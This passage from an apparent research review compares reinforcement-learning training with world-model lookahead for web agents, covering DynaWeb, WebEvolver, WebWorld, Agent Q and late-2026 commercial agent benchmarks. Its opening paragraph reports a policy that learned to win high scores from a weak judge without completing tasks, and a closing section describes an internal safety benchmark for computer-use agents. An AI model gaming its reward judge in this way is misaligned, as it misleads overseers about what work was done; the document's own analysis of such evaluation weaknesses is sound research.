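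The results also depend on the judge. When an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B judged the attempts, training rewards rose but actual success was much lower, because the policy had learned to get high scores from the judge without completing the tasks. An 8B judge trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts avoided this problem and produced an agent as good as the one trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A scorer in a lookahead system has similar weaknesses, but when a judge is used for training, its mistakes become part of the policy's weights.

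Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used no live practice in the second stage of training *RMSWeb*. They compared successful and failed runs of the same task and found the last point where the two took different actions on similar pages. This gave 4,500 difficult decisions, each with a known right action. The policy proposed several actions for each decision, and a rule scored them 1, 0.7, 0.3 or 0 by how closely they matched the right one.

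With graded scores, GRPO can reinforce a mistake, because the least wrong proposal has a positive advantage even when every proposal is wrong. Liu and colleagues skip the comparison when no proposal is good enough and train on the known right action instead. The 8B agent reached 60.6 percent on Online-Mind2Web without this fallback, and 60.8 percent when trained on all recorded steps instead of only the difficult ones. Both are barely above the 59.4 percent from imitation, so the full method's 7-point gain depended heavily on the fallback and the selection of difficult steps.

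A policy trained this way gets no credit for a valid route that differs from the recorded one. If the recorded run reached the disks through "Electronics", typing "512 GB disk" into the search box would score 0, even if it worked just as well.

An agent trained with reinforcement learning doesn't always outscore one trained without it. *BrowserForge* (2026) reports 38.0 percent on Online-Mind2Web for a 9B agent trained only by imitation, against 36.7 percent for GUI-Libra-8B, which also used reinforcement learning. The difference is four tasks, and the imitation-only agent learned from more than twice as many runs.

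### DynaWeb practises on predicted pages

Training on live sites is slow, and a half-trained agent may place real orders. *DynaWeb* replaces the site with a world model during training. The starting policy is NNetNav, a version of Llama-3.1-8B already trained to imitate recorded runs. The world model is GPT-oss-120b, trained on real page changes from such runs. It describes what an action would change, then applies that description to the current page's accessibility tree to produce a complete new page for the policy to act on.

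Each simulated attempt starts from a real page, often one from the middle of a recorded run, and lasts at most five steps. A model then judges whether the attempt completed the task, and this judgment is the reward. Successful recorded runs replace a random half of the simulated attempts. The policy update closely resembles GRPO but limits the change in probability for a whole attempt instead of for each token.

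| Agent based on Llama-3.1-8B | WebArena | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
| NNetNav (imitation only) | 15.8% | 28.5% |
| Lookahead with a world model | 22.4% | 25.1% |
| WebRL | 26.7% | 30.8% |
| DynaWeb, untrained world model | 20.9% | 28.6% |
| DynaWeb | 31.0% | 35.4% |

These are averages over sites. DynaWeb nearly doubled its starting policy's success rate on WebArena and gained 7 points on the live sites of WebVoyager. The comparison with the lookahead agent is less certain because the paper doesn't specify whether that agent's policy had the same imitation training. The paper also lists GPT-4o at 14.3 percent on WebArena, but the five per-site results behind that average are identical to those in WebAgent-R1 for the smaller WebArena-Lite.

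The most informative comparison is between DynaWeb's trained and untrained world models. With the same policy, training method and recorded runs, the untrained model gave no real improvement on WebVoyager and only about 5 points on WebArena. Good predictions account for the other 10 points gained on WebArena. WebDreamer and the WMA agent also gained little from a weak simulator, although they used it to choose actions rather than to train the policy.

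Success peaked when simulated attempts lasted four or five steps. Shorter attempts gave the policy too little practice at connected actions, and longer ones accumulated errors. The measured error rates make this accumulation plausible. Predictions of small changes within a page matched the actual result 97 percent of the time. About 36 percent of actions opened a whole new page, and 12 percent of the predictions for those pages were completely wrong. Combined, these rates give a serious error on about 6 percent of steps. If errors are independent, 27 percent of five-step attempts and 46 percent of ten-step attempts contain at least one serious error.

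In DynaWeb, policies trained only on simulated attempts did worse than the policy trained only by imitation. Policies trained on a mix with about 40 percent real runs did much better, and adding more real runs helped little. DynaWeb reduces the need for live practice, but it still needs recorded runs to build the world model and to keep the policy from learning that model's mistakes. WebWorld and WebEvolver use their world models for lookahead as well as training.

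### Learning to predict the results of its own actions

Zhang and colleagues train the policy itself to predict the results of actions. Their method, early experience, requires no reward and starts from recorded expert runs. On each page of a run, the policy proposes several actions that differ from the expert's, and the software carries them out and saves the resulting pages.

In the version called implicit world modeling, the policy first learns to predict these pages:

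$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IWM}} = -\sum \log p_\theta(s' \mid s, a)$$

Here $s$ is the page, $a$ the action tried and $s'$ the page that followed. The policy later uses the same weights $\theta$ to choose actions. For example, if the policy has tried an invalid date on a booking form, it learns to predict the error message. It then learns to imitate the expert actions as usual. In a second version, called self-reflection, a language model uses the resulting pages to explain why the expert's action was better. The policy learns to produce this explanation together with the expert's action.

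| Benchmark | Base model | Imitation | With prediction | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 41.8% | 60.2% | 52.7% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 51.6% | 56.2% | 62.2% |
| WebShop | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| WebArena-Lite | Llama-3.2-3B | 6.1% | 8.5% | 7.3% |
| WebArena-Lite | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.2% | 7.3% | 6.1% |
| WebArena-Lite | Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

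All versions trained for the same number of steps, so longer training doesn't explain the gains. The gains are large on WebShop, where early experience with an eighth of the expert runs beat imitation of all of them. They are much less certain on WebArena-Lite, where prediction raised the total across the three models from 25 to 40 successes in 495 attempts, which is just within sampling error. The agents were also weak to begin with; the same Llama-3.1-8B reached 20.6 percent after imitation in the WebAgent-R1 experiments.

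One comparison suggests that early experience helps because the policy sees the consequences of the alternative actions. Training the 8B policy on explanations that left out the alternatives and their results, and covered only the expert's actions, lowered its success on WebShop from 47.3 to 25.0 percent. Training it to prefer the expert's action over the alternatives, without showing it the resulting pages, raised success to 53.1 percent, which is less than either version of early experience achieved.

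At inference time, this policy makes no separate prediction and compares no candidates, but it can still benefit from what it learned about consequences during training. It is unclear whether the policy anticipates results when it acts, because practice at predicting pages may simply have made it better at reading them.

Early experience still has the difficulties of real-execution search, because the agent has to try several actions on the same page. But it tries them during training, when a sandbox is easier to provide.

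The benefit of early experience lasted through later reinforcement learning. On WebShop, ALFWorld and a question-answering benchmark, policies trained with early experience always finished ahead of those trained only by imitation after the same GRPO training, although the gap sometimes narrowed.

### Does training reduce the variety of actions?

Reinforcement learning makes successful actions more probable and other actions less probable. A trained policy may therefore propose fewer distinct actions, which would lower the coverage $c$ that lookahead depends on.

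OpenWebRL provides some evidence against this fear. Yang and colleagues measured the share of tasks an agent solved at least once in up to four attempts. This share was higher after reinforcement learning than before, and it exceeded 90 percent with four attempts. They suggest that the agent had learned a richer set of strategies. But better single attempts would raise this share even if the attempts became more alike. For example, an agent with a 67 percent chance of success on each of four independent attempts would solve 99 percent of tasks.

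Coverage of whole tasks therefore rose, at least over four attempts, while variety may have fallen. Even so, the trained policy leaves a selector less room to improve results. With $p$ at 0.67 and $c$ at about 0.9, a selector choosing among four finished attempts would have to pick a successful one about 74 percent of the time when one exists to match the success rate of a single attempt. Nobody has measured these figures for single clicks, which matter more for simulated lookahead.

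An agent's training can also lack variety. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) tested ten open agents on 37 basic skills, such as filtering a list or filling in a form. All ten did worst on dragging skills, with an average success rate of 12.4 percent. Agents specialized in web or computer use were worse than general models at dragging but better at typing. The researchers think that training on whole tasks favours common actions. In the older benchmarks they examined, only 0.3 percent of the skill labels involved dragging.

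### Sites the policy has not practised on

A high score may partly reflect practice on the benchmark's own sites. WebAgent-R1 split WebArena's 812 tasks into 647 for training and 165 for testing. The test tasks are new to the policy, but it has already used the same shop and forum many times. DynaWeb trained a separate policy for each benchmark, using recorded runs from the kind of site that benchmark uses. OpenWebRL removed training tasks that overlapped with the benchmarks but doesn't mention excluding the benchmarks' sites from training.

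Pham-Dinh and colleagues tested transfer more strictly. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 3,128 short runs, each practising a single skill on an artificial site. On 13 sites it had never seen, its success at single skills rose by 24.9 points. The gain did not carry over directly to full tasks, because the policy had learned only short sequences of actions.

The researchers then added an untrained copy of the same model as a planner, which splits a task into steps and hands them to the trained policy. Success rose by 9.3 points on WebArena-Lite, 16.1 on Online-Mind2Web and 20.0 on WebVoyager, although the agent had not trained on runs from any of these benchmarks. These gains combine the effects of training and planning, but they show that a small model can apply skills learned on artificial sites to real ones if a separate planner organizes the task.

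*WebHarbor* tests transfer with reinforcement learning. Its developers built working copies of 153 real websites and trained a 4B agent on 2,288 tasks from 123 of them. They kept all 15 WebVoyager sites out of training, so the agent's results there can't come from practice on copies of those sites. Online-Mind2Web is a weaker test of transfer because the agent trained on copies of most of its sites, though on none of its original tasks. The developers report that the agent generalizes to unseen tasks and competes with the leading open agents on live benchmarks.

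Copies of websites also let an agent practise actions it can't safely try on a live site. About a third of WebHarbor's tasks require logging in, and a similar share make lasting changes such as a booking. Awadallah and colleagues built six artificial sites for the same reason, including an email service and a marketplace. They also trained Fara-1.5 to handle irreversible steps without predicting their results. Unless the user has already given permission, the agent fills in an order but asks before submitting it.

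## Studies that measure training and lookahead together

Most training studies and lookahead studies used different models and tests, so their gains are hard to compare. A few research groups have measured both on the same tasks, some with the same base model.

### WebEvolver trains the policy and then adds lookahead

*WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had Llama-3.3-70B practise on 1,516 tasks on live websites. The model graded its own attempts, and the researchers trained it on those it graded as successful. They used the same runs to train a second copy as a world model, which predicts the next page's accessibility tree. The policy then practised on simulated pages, for up to seven steps per run, on tasks it had failed on the real sites. The researchers added the simulated runs that passed the model's own check to the training data.

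At inference time, the trained policy proposed up to three actions. The world model and the policy continued each action for one or two simulated steps, and GPT-4o scored the results with the usual three verdicts.

| Agent | WebVoyager (473 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (53 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama-3.3-70B | 33.0% | 18.9% |
| After one round of self-training | 38.7% | 15.1% |
| After three rounds | 38.7% | 17.0% |
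| After one round, with simulated runs added | 42.5% | 22.6% |
| Same policy, lookahead at depth 1 | 46.2% | 28.3% |
| Same policy, lookahead at depth 2 | 51.4% | 24.5% |

On WebVoyager, training added 9.5 points (interval about 3 to 16), and depth-2 lookahead added another 8.9 (interval about 3 to 15). The simulated runs account for 3.8 points of the training gain, and depth-1 lookahead added 3.7 points, but either of these smaller gains could be due to chance.

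Depth 2 did better than depth 1 on WebVoyager but slightly worse on Mind2Web-Live, where it solved 13 tasks and depth 1 solved 15. The effect of depth also varied widely between sites. Going from depth 1 to depth 2 raised the number of solved Cambridge Dictionary tasks from 14 to 27 out of 43 but lowered the number of solved Google Maps tasks from 28 to 18 out of 41.

The result was better at depth 2 even though the predicted pages were worse. GPT-4o rated the world model's pages 73 out of 100 after one step, 52 after two, and 45 from the third step on. Either a poor second page still helps the scorer, or the gain has another cause. GPT-4o's own pages, written without special training, received ratings of 40 after one step and about 37 after that, so most of the error was there from the start. Yet a version of WebDreamer that used GPT-4o's predictions solved 44.6 percent of the WebVoyager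 tasks, only 1.6 points less than the agent with the trained world model at depth 1. In WebDreamer, GPT-4o describes changes instead of writing whole pages, which may be easier.

WebEvolver also provides evidence that training reduces the variety of a policy's proposals. Fang and colleagues found it hard to get different actions from the trained policy by sampling alone, so they instructed it to propose actions it had not already suggested.

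### GPT-4o as both scorer and judge

In WebEvolver, GPT-4o both scored the candidate actions and judged whether the agent had completed the task, which could inflate the measured gain from lookahead. For example, if GPT-4o tends to miss when an answer breaks a condition such as a price limit, it would steer the agent towards such answers and then accept them.

In a hypothetical example, an agent actually succeeds 40 percent of the time with or without lookahead, but the judge wrongly accepts 5 percent of its failures without lookahead and 15 percent with it. The measured success rates would be 43 and 49 percent, so lookahead would appear to add 6 points without improving the agent.

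The training gain is less exposed to this problem because Llama-3.3-70B, not GPT-4o, selected the training runs. But the two methods then differ in another way, because only lookahead had help from GPT-4o. Human judges could remove the first problem, and removing the second would require using the same model to score candidate actions and select training runs.

### WebWorld's case for using world models in training

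In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger world model and tested it in both roles. They trained it on 1.06 million examples. About half are general conversation, question answering and descriptions of page changes, and most of the rest are recorded browsing runs.

To test it as a source of training data, they generated 8,000 successful runs on simulated pages and trained two policies to imitate them.

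| Policy | MiniWoB++ before | MiniWoB++ after | WebArena before | WebArena after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.4% | 59.3% | 9.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.9% | 63.2% | 15.1% | 24.3% |

The 8B model's reported gain of 10.9 points on WebArena is doubtful. Its results by site imply that it solved about 14 percent of the tasks before training, not the published 9.8 percent, which would make the gain about 7 points. The same calculation comes within half a point of the published averages for the other three WebArena results.

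Lookahead had a much smaller effect. On MiniWoB++, an agent that solved 64.3 percent of tasks without lookahead solved between 64.8 and 67.5 percent with WebWorld's predictions. With GPT-4o as the world model, it solved 63.8 percent. The agent did best when GPT-5 compared the predicted pages in pairs. When GPT-4o made the same comparisons, the agent solved 65.5 percent, so the scorer mattered at least as much as the choice between these world models.

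Xiao and colleagues conclude that world models are more valuable for producing training data than for lookahead. Their experiments don't test this directly, because the two methods started from different policies. The lookahead agent started at 64.3 percent, which matches GPT-4o's score in the same paper, while the training experiments used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Even after training, the 14B model scored slightly below that starting point. The weaker policies had more mistakes to fix, so lookahead might have helped them more too.

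The MiniWoB++ scores also have standard errors of about 2 points. The best lookahead gain is 3.2 points and the 14B model's training gain is 8.3, a difference of 5.1 points with an interval from about −3 to 13. The 3.2-point gain is the highest of eight set-ups, so it probably overstates what lookahead adds.

The choice of tasks also favours training. MiniWoB++ tasks take only four or five steps on small artificial pages, so there is little to foresee. The lookahead results don't cover WebArena, where tasks are longer and a mistake wastes more time. Xiao and colleagues cite the experiments by Qian and colleagues in support, but the agents in those experiments mostly chose for themselves when to simulate, whereas WebWorld's lookahead ran in a fixed loop.

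Training might tolerate a poor world model better than lookahead does. Fang and colleagues argue that invented details do little harm in training, because the policy only has to learn which actions suit which kinds of page. The policy can still learn to sort by price from a page that lists the wrong disks. In lookahead, an invented detail can change which action the agent takes. WebWorld's predictions also tend to be too optimistic, which makes bad candidate actions harder to reject.

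But bad predictions also hurt training, since *DynaWeb* gained much less with an untrained world model. Its trained policy beat a lookahead agent, which is consistent with WebWorld's result, but the two agents may not have started from the same policy. Running WebWorld's lookahead on the untrained Qwen3-14B would be a simple and more direct test.

### Agent Q used search for training and again at test time

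*Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024), an older system, combined the two methods using the real site instead of a world model. It ran Monte Carlo tree search on practice tasks, trained the policy on what the search found, and then searched again with the trained policy during the test.

During practice, the policy proposed several actions on each page, and a second copy of the base model ranked them. The search followed promising actions to the end of the task and recorded how often each led to success. The value of an action combined this success rate with its rank. When two actions on the same page had clearly different values, they became a training pair, with a better action $a^+$ and a worse one $a^-$. The policy then learned from each pair by direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

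$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^+)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^-)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a^-)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the data, $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in the action probabilities. With $\beta = 1$, the loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.22 if the better action becomes twice as probable and the worse one half as probable.

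Putta and colleagues tested the method on OpenTable, a live restaurant-booking site, with Llama-3-70B.

| Policy | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.6% | – |
| Trained to imitate 600 successful runs | 67.2% | 84.3% |
| Then trained on search data | 81.7% | 95.4% |

Imitating successful runs on this one site produced by far the largest gain. Training on search data then raised the policy's success rate by 14.5 points without any search at test time, which is most of the 17.1 points that search added to the earlier policy. Using search with the newly trained policy added another 13.7 points.

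Those results with search may be too high. In the procedure that Putta and colleagues describe, the search receives the final reward of every completed attempt. On OpenTable, GPT-4V set this reward by judging whether the booking was right, and it also judged success. If the search used these judgments during the test, it could keep trying until GPT-4V judged a booking to be right, which a deployed agent could not do.

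Completing an attempt on OpenTable also makes a reservation, so a search that completes several attempts could book several tables. Putta and colleagues warn that mistakes during search can be hard to reverse and that this limits where Agent Q can operate safely.

### Both methods on one base model

The most useful experiments test the same base model with neither further training nor lookahead, with each alone, and with both. Agent Q reports all four results on 1,087 test tasks in WebShop, the simulated shop.

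*Bel* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same four results for reranking. The policies choose actions on phone, web and desktop screens. At each step, the policy generates a first choice and eight more samples. The software draws each proposed click on a separate copy of the screenshot, and a separate model, Jev, estimates the probability that the action is right. The agent replaces the first choice only if that choice's probability is below a set threshold and another action's probability is higher by a set margin. Without this rule, reranking would overrule too many of a strong policy's correct choices.

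They used this procedure with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and with GUI-R1-3B, a version of the same model that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning.

| Test | Neither | Training only | Selection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, complete tasks (Agent Q) | 28.6% | 38.4% or 41.5% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
| Six sets of recorded steps (Bel) | 46.7% | 60.7% | 58.8% | 65.4% |
| Multimodal-Mind2Web, recorded steps (Bel) | 19.3% | 38.0% | 32.5% | 50.8% |

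The first row has two training figures because Putta and colleagues give two different scores for the policy they compare Agent Q with.

In the first two rows, training and selection fix some of the same mistakes. On the six sets, reranking added 12.1 points to the untrained policy but only 4.7 to the trained one, as we would expect from the inequality $cq > p$. On WebShop, once the agent could search, training added only 2.1 points, which is within sampling error.

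However, a trained policy doesn't always gain much less from selection. In the third row, reranking added 13.2 points to the untrained policy and 12.8 to the trained one, so the gains from training and reranking are nearly additive. Training may have raised the coverage $c$ along with $p$ on these web pages, leaving the selector as much room for improvement as before.

The selector also affects the comparison. When Qwen3-VL-8B chose among the same marked candidates on the six sets, it added 7.6 points to the untrained policy and 2.1 to the trained one, about half of what Jev added. Jev is an outside model that Fan and colleagues accessed over the internet, so the figures for selection include the effect of whatever Jev had learned elsewhere. These figures also measure single steps on recorded screens, and Bel doesn't predict pages.

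The study of WM-R1, the system for phone apps, comes closer to testing simulation. Han and Qian compared its results with those of UI-R1, a policy trained by reinforcement learning without a simulator. On AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, fixed lookahead with the 3B base model scored 20.6 percent and UI-R1 scored 18.6 percent. With 7B models, fixed lookahead scored 28.7 percent and UI-R1 scored 30.8 percent. Both differences amount to two or three tasks, so neither method has a clear lead.

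WM-R1 solved 39.8 percent of tasks with the 7B model, but it could still call the simulator while acting. A version without written reasoning solved 34.6 percent. This version apparently couldn't use the simulator when choosing actions, because the calls are part of the reasoning. Its lead of about 6 points over fixed lookahead is within sampling error for 116 tasks.

A policy can also learn to write its own forecasts, which makes the two methods harder to separate. *Internalizing the Future* reports that a policy trained only on the format of forecasts writes convincing ones that are poor predictions. The researchers got better results by training a 2B model on many runs annotated with what happened later, then rewarding it for accurate forecasts as well as successful tasks. They tested this method on search and mathematics problems, so its value for clicking through websites is unknown.

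### Published WebArena-Lite results side by side

WebArena-Lite is the benchmark with the most published results for both methods. The table combines results from several papers. The third column gives each model's success rate without the method.

| System and method | Policy | Without | With | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, lookahead | GPT-4o | 13.9% | 28.5% | 165 tasks, world model trained on the same sites |
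| Web-Shepherd, reranking | GPT-4o | 31.5% | 39.4% | 165 tasks, trained scorer |
| WebArbiter, reranking | GPT-4o | 31.5% | 47.0% | About 155 tasks, trained scorer |
| WebOperator, real-execution search | GPT-4o | 47.7% | 60.0% | 155 tasks, prompts include runs from the same sites |
| WebRL, policy training | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.5% | 42.4% | 165 tasks, practice on the same sites |
| WebAgent-R1, policy training | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.5% | 44.8% | 165 tasks, practice on the same sites |

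Training has the largest gains in the table, but the table doesn't establish that it is the better method, because the policy changes whenever the method does. No row applies lookahead to Llama-3.1-8B or trains GPT-4o. The 8B model started at 8.5 percent, partly because it was new to this kind of task, and even plain imitation more than doubled its score.

The surrounding software differs too. GPT-4o's success rate without lookahead varies by 34 points across the table. That is more than any lookahead method added and nearly as much as WebAgent-R1 gained from training.

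Scores from benchmarks with similar names can't fill the gaps either. WebRL with Llama-3.1-8B scored 42.4 percent on WebArena-Lite, but DynaWeb's comparison lists it at 26.7 percent on the full WebArena. The table also omits what each system needed for training and for each step.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair experiment would test one open-weight model before and after training. Each version would act reactively, rerank candidate actions, and choose actions by predicting the pages they lead to, in separate tests. Comparing the six resulting agents would show how much training, comparing candidates, and prediction each add, and whether their gains overlap.

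Both methods would have access to the same world model, scorer and recorded runs. The world model would predict pages for lookahead and simulate practice for training. The scorer would rate the candidates for lookahead and provide the reward for training. A separate check, preferably a program that inspects the site's data, would decide whether each task had succeeded, and neither method could use it during training or testing.

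The tasks should include both sites used in training and sites not used in training, and the experiment should have far more tasks than usual. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 40 to 45 percent, it needs about 1,500 tasks per agent if the results are independent. If every agent attempts the same tasks and two agents get different results on only a fifth of them, about 620 tasks are enough. With WebArena-Lite's 165 tasks, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of at least about 15 points between independent results. The researchers should also repeat the training several times, because one run may turn out unusually well or badly, and adding test tasks doesn't reveal this.

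*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) comes close to part of this design. Its experiments use one base model as the policy, scorer and world model, at three levels of strength, and vary the lookahead depth from 1 to 3. They also test giving the policy written tutorials, an alternative that requires few resources and that other comparisons omit, but they don't include a trained policy. The table shows success rates with a limit of 50 steps.

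| Agent | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking | 32.5% | 47.4% | 65.1% |
| Reranking, with tutorials | 45.7% | 55.4% | 70.9% |
| Lookahead at depth 1, with tutorials | 40.2% | 54.0% | 71.7% |

Tutorials raised success rates by 6 to 13 points. When the agents with tutorials also predicted the results of their actions, the 8B model's success rate fell and the other two models' rates changed little. Since a page of instructions can help this much, a fair comparison should give every agent the same instructions.

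Total computation is the hardest condition to match because training happens once and lookahead happens at every step, so the comparison has to specify how many tasks the agent will perform. In the disk example, lookahead needed twelve extra calls per step, or 120 for a ten-step task. To train OpenWebRL, Yang and colleagues collected about 54,000 task attempts, which would be 540,000 calls at ten steps each. Lookahead would use that many extra calls in 4,500 tasks. This rough count omits the judge and the weight updates, which would add to the computation for training, and it assumes that every call uses the same amount of computation.

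### When training costs less than lookahead

The same reasoning works with money. Suppose that training a policy costs \$5,000, that lookahead adds \$0.10 to each task, and that both agents succeed equally often. These prices are invented, but they make the calculation easy to follow. Training has paid for itself after

$$N = \frac{5{,}000}{0.10} = 50{,}000 \text{ tasks}$$

Below that number, lookahead is cheaper. A company whose agent performs 10,000 tasks a month would reach that number in five months, but a person who uses an agent a few times a day would never reach it.

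If the success rates differ, the value of a completed task matters too. Let $F$ be the cost of training, $d$ the extra cost of lookahead per task, $v$ the value of a completed task, and $s_T$ and $s_L$ the success rates with training and with lookahead. The break-even point is

$$N = \frac{F}{d + v\,(s_T - s_L)}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. If a completed task is worth \$1 and the trained policy succeeds 5 points more often, training pays for itself after about 33,000 tasks. If it succeeds 5 points less often, it takes 100,000. At 10 points less often, the lost tasks cancel out the savings and training never pays for itself.

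Changes to websites can reverse the result. If the sites change so much every three months that the company has to retrain the policy from scratch, it spends \$5,000 for every 30,000 tasks, or about \$0.17 per task, and lookahead at \$0.10 is cheaper however long the agent runs. If a \$1,000 update is enough each time, both methods will have cost \$7,000 after seven months, and training is cheaper from then on.

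Lookahead may also have a fixed cost. Training the 8B version of WebWorld took about 1,570 hours of computing time on A100 chips, or about \$3,140 at an assumed price of \$2 per hour. If a developer had to pay for both the policy and such a world model, training the policy would leave only an extra \$1,860 to recover, which takes 18,600 tasks. A developer who downloads a published world model avoids this cost.

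A world model can also become outdated when a site changes. One trained on many websites may work better after a redesign than a policy trained on a single shopping site, but the WMA agent gained much less on unfamiliar websites than on those in its training data. If the world model needs retraining as often as the policy does, lookahead loses much of its cost advantage on changing sites.

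## Observations of current browser agents on live websites

Most experiments on lookahead and training used GPT-4o or small open models. The commercial agents of late 2026 are far stronger, and their developers publish scores and some details of how the agents work. This evidence is newer but harder to interpret, because any two commercial agents differ in many ways.

### Scores in late 2026

Many of the newest scores are for *computer-use agents*, which control a whole desktop with a mouse and keyboard and use the browser as one program among several. Developers often test them on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares leading models on edition 2.1, generally at each model's highest effort setting. For live websites, the news site Aigazine lists results on Online-Mind2Web. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* covers 100 live tasks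 that the company runs with its own open-source software.

| Model | Benchmark | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | OSWorld 2.1 | 89.3% | Offline tasks, partial credit |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OSWorld 2.1 | 87.2% | Offline tasks, partial credit |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | OSWorld 2.1 | 81.5% | Offline tasks, partial credit |
| GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.1 | 79.5% | Offline tasks, partial credit |
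| GPT-5.4 | Online-Mind2Web | 92.8% | Live sites, screenshots |
| ChatGPT Atlas Agent Mode | Online-Mind2Web | 70.9% | Live sites |
| Claude Fable 5 | BU Bench V1 | 80.0% | Live sites |
| GPT-5.5 | BU Bench V1 | 68.0% | Live sites |

The top four models are all recent. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, at first making it available only to selected cybersecurity defenders (Franzen, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra began rolling out on 3 September, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026).

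OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the improvements. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3 percent at its launch, so the new score should be about 64.5 percent if both models took the same version of the test.

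The OSWorld results in the table do not directly measure performance on live websites. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the offline set of edition 2.0 as the tasks that work without internet access. The live results are for earlier models. Fable 5's 12-point lead on BU Bench has an interval of about 0 to 24 points.

### One model with several scores

Scores depend heavily on whether a benchmark gives partial credit. Tabbit, which reproduces Anthropic's figures, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9 percent on OSWorld 2.0 with partial credit. AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026) lists the same model at 41.7 percent when every checkpoint in a task must pass. If an agent passes each checkpoint independently with a probability of 0.779, three or four checkpoints per task would produce this gap. The stricter figure is closer to the success rates in the lookahead experiments.

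Developers also change the tests. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.4 percent on OSWorld 2.0 in Anthropic's figures and 70.2 percent in OpenAI's. OpenAI says it used the official settings for Claude models rather than the modified tasks and grading that Anthropic used for Fable 5.1.

On live sites, the differences can be larger. *Fara-1.5* reported 83.4 percent on Online-Mind2Web for an agent using GPT-5.4, which is 9.4 points below Aigazine's listed score for the same model. With 300 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference is about 4 to 15 points, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain it.

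Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (October 2025) shows the same problem for older agents. It lists official leaderboard results next to measurements by Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for agents.

| Agent | Online-Mind2Web, leaderboard | Online-Mind2Web, Browserbase | WebVoyager, leaderboard | WebVoyager, Browserbase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 65.7% | 88.9% | 79.9% |
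| OpenAI's computer-using agent | 61.3% | 44.3% | 87.0% | 61.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.0% | – | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 61.0% | – | 69.4% |

Gemini leads OpenAI's agent on WebVoyager by 2 points on the leaderboard and by 19 points in Browserbase's measurements. The leaderboard's Online-Mind2Web score is for Operator, OpenAI's finished product, while Browserbase appears to have tested the model through OpenAI's API. Some of the gap may therefore come from the software around the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) warns that such tests are sensitive to the agent's environment and system instructions.

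Many of these gaps are as large as the reported gains from simulated lookahead, so comparing one group's lookahead agent with another's commercial agent would reveal very little about lookahead.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and describes targeted training for professional environments. In one example, from *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026), OpenAI is working with Ironclad, a contracting software company, to turn real contracting workflows into tasks for training and testing its agents.

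Current models can also reason for a long time before they act. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took more than four minutes to produce its first word in independent tests. Those tests didn't involve browsing, and an agent would probably reason less before an easy click, but a pause that long before each of ten actions would add more than 40 minutes to a task.

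A better model can also be faster. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes.

Some systems also divide work between several copies of a model. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, each doing part of a job. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent as a single agent and 93.3 percent with several agents (R&D World, 2026). The extra agents could have helped by searching in more places, checking each other's answers, or using more computation.

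These disclosures don't show whether any of the agents also runs an explicit search or uses a separate world model. Companies keep many details private, so the lack of any mention of a method isn't evidence that they don't use it.

### Checks before an action

Under a confirmation policy, OpenAI's agents wait for the user's input on consequential decisions. They also have a system called Auto-review, which can deny an action the agent proposes. Like reranking, Auto-review adds a second judgement after the trained policy proposes an action and before the agent executes it, but it is meant to block unsafe actions rather than find the most useful one.

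OpenAI tested two models with and without Auto-review on computer-use tasks it chose because they tend to provoke misbehaviour. The figures are scores on its internal safety benchmark, where lower is better.

| Model | Without Auto-review | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

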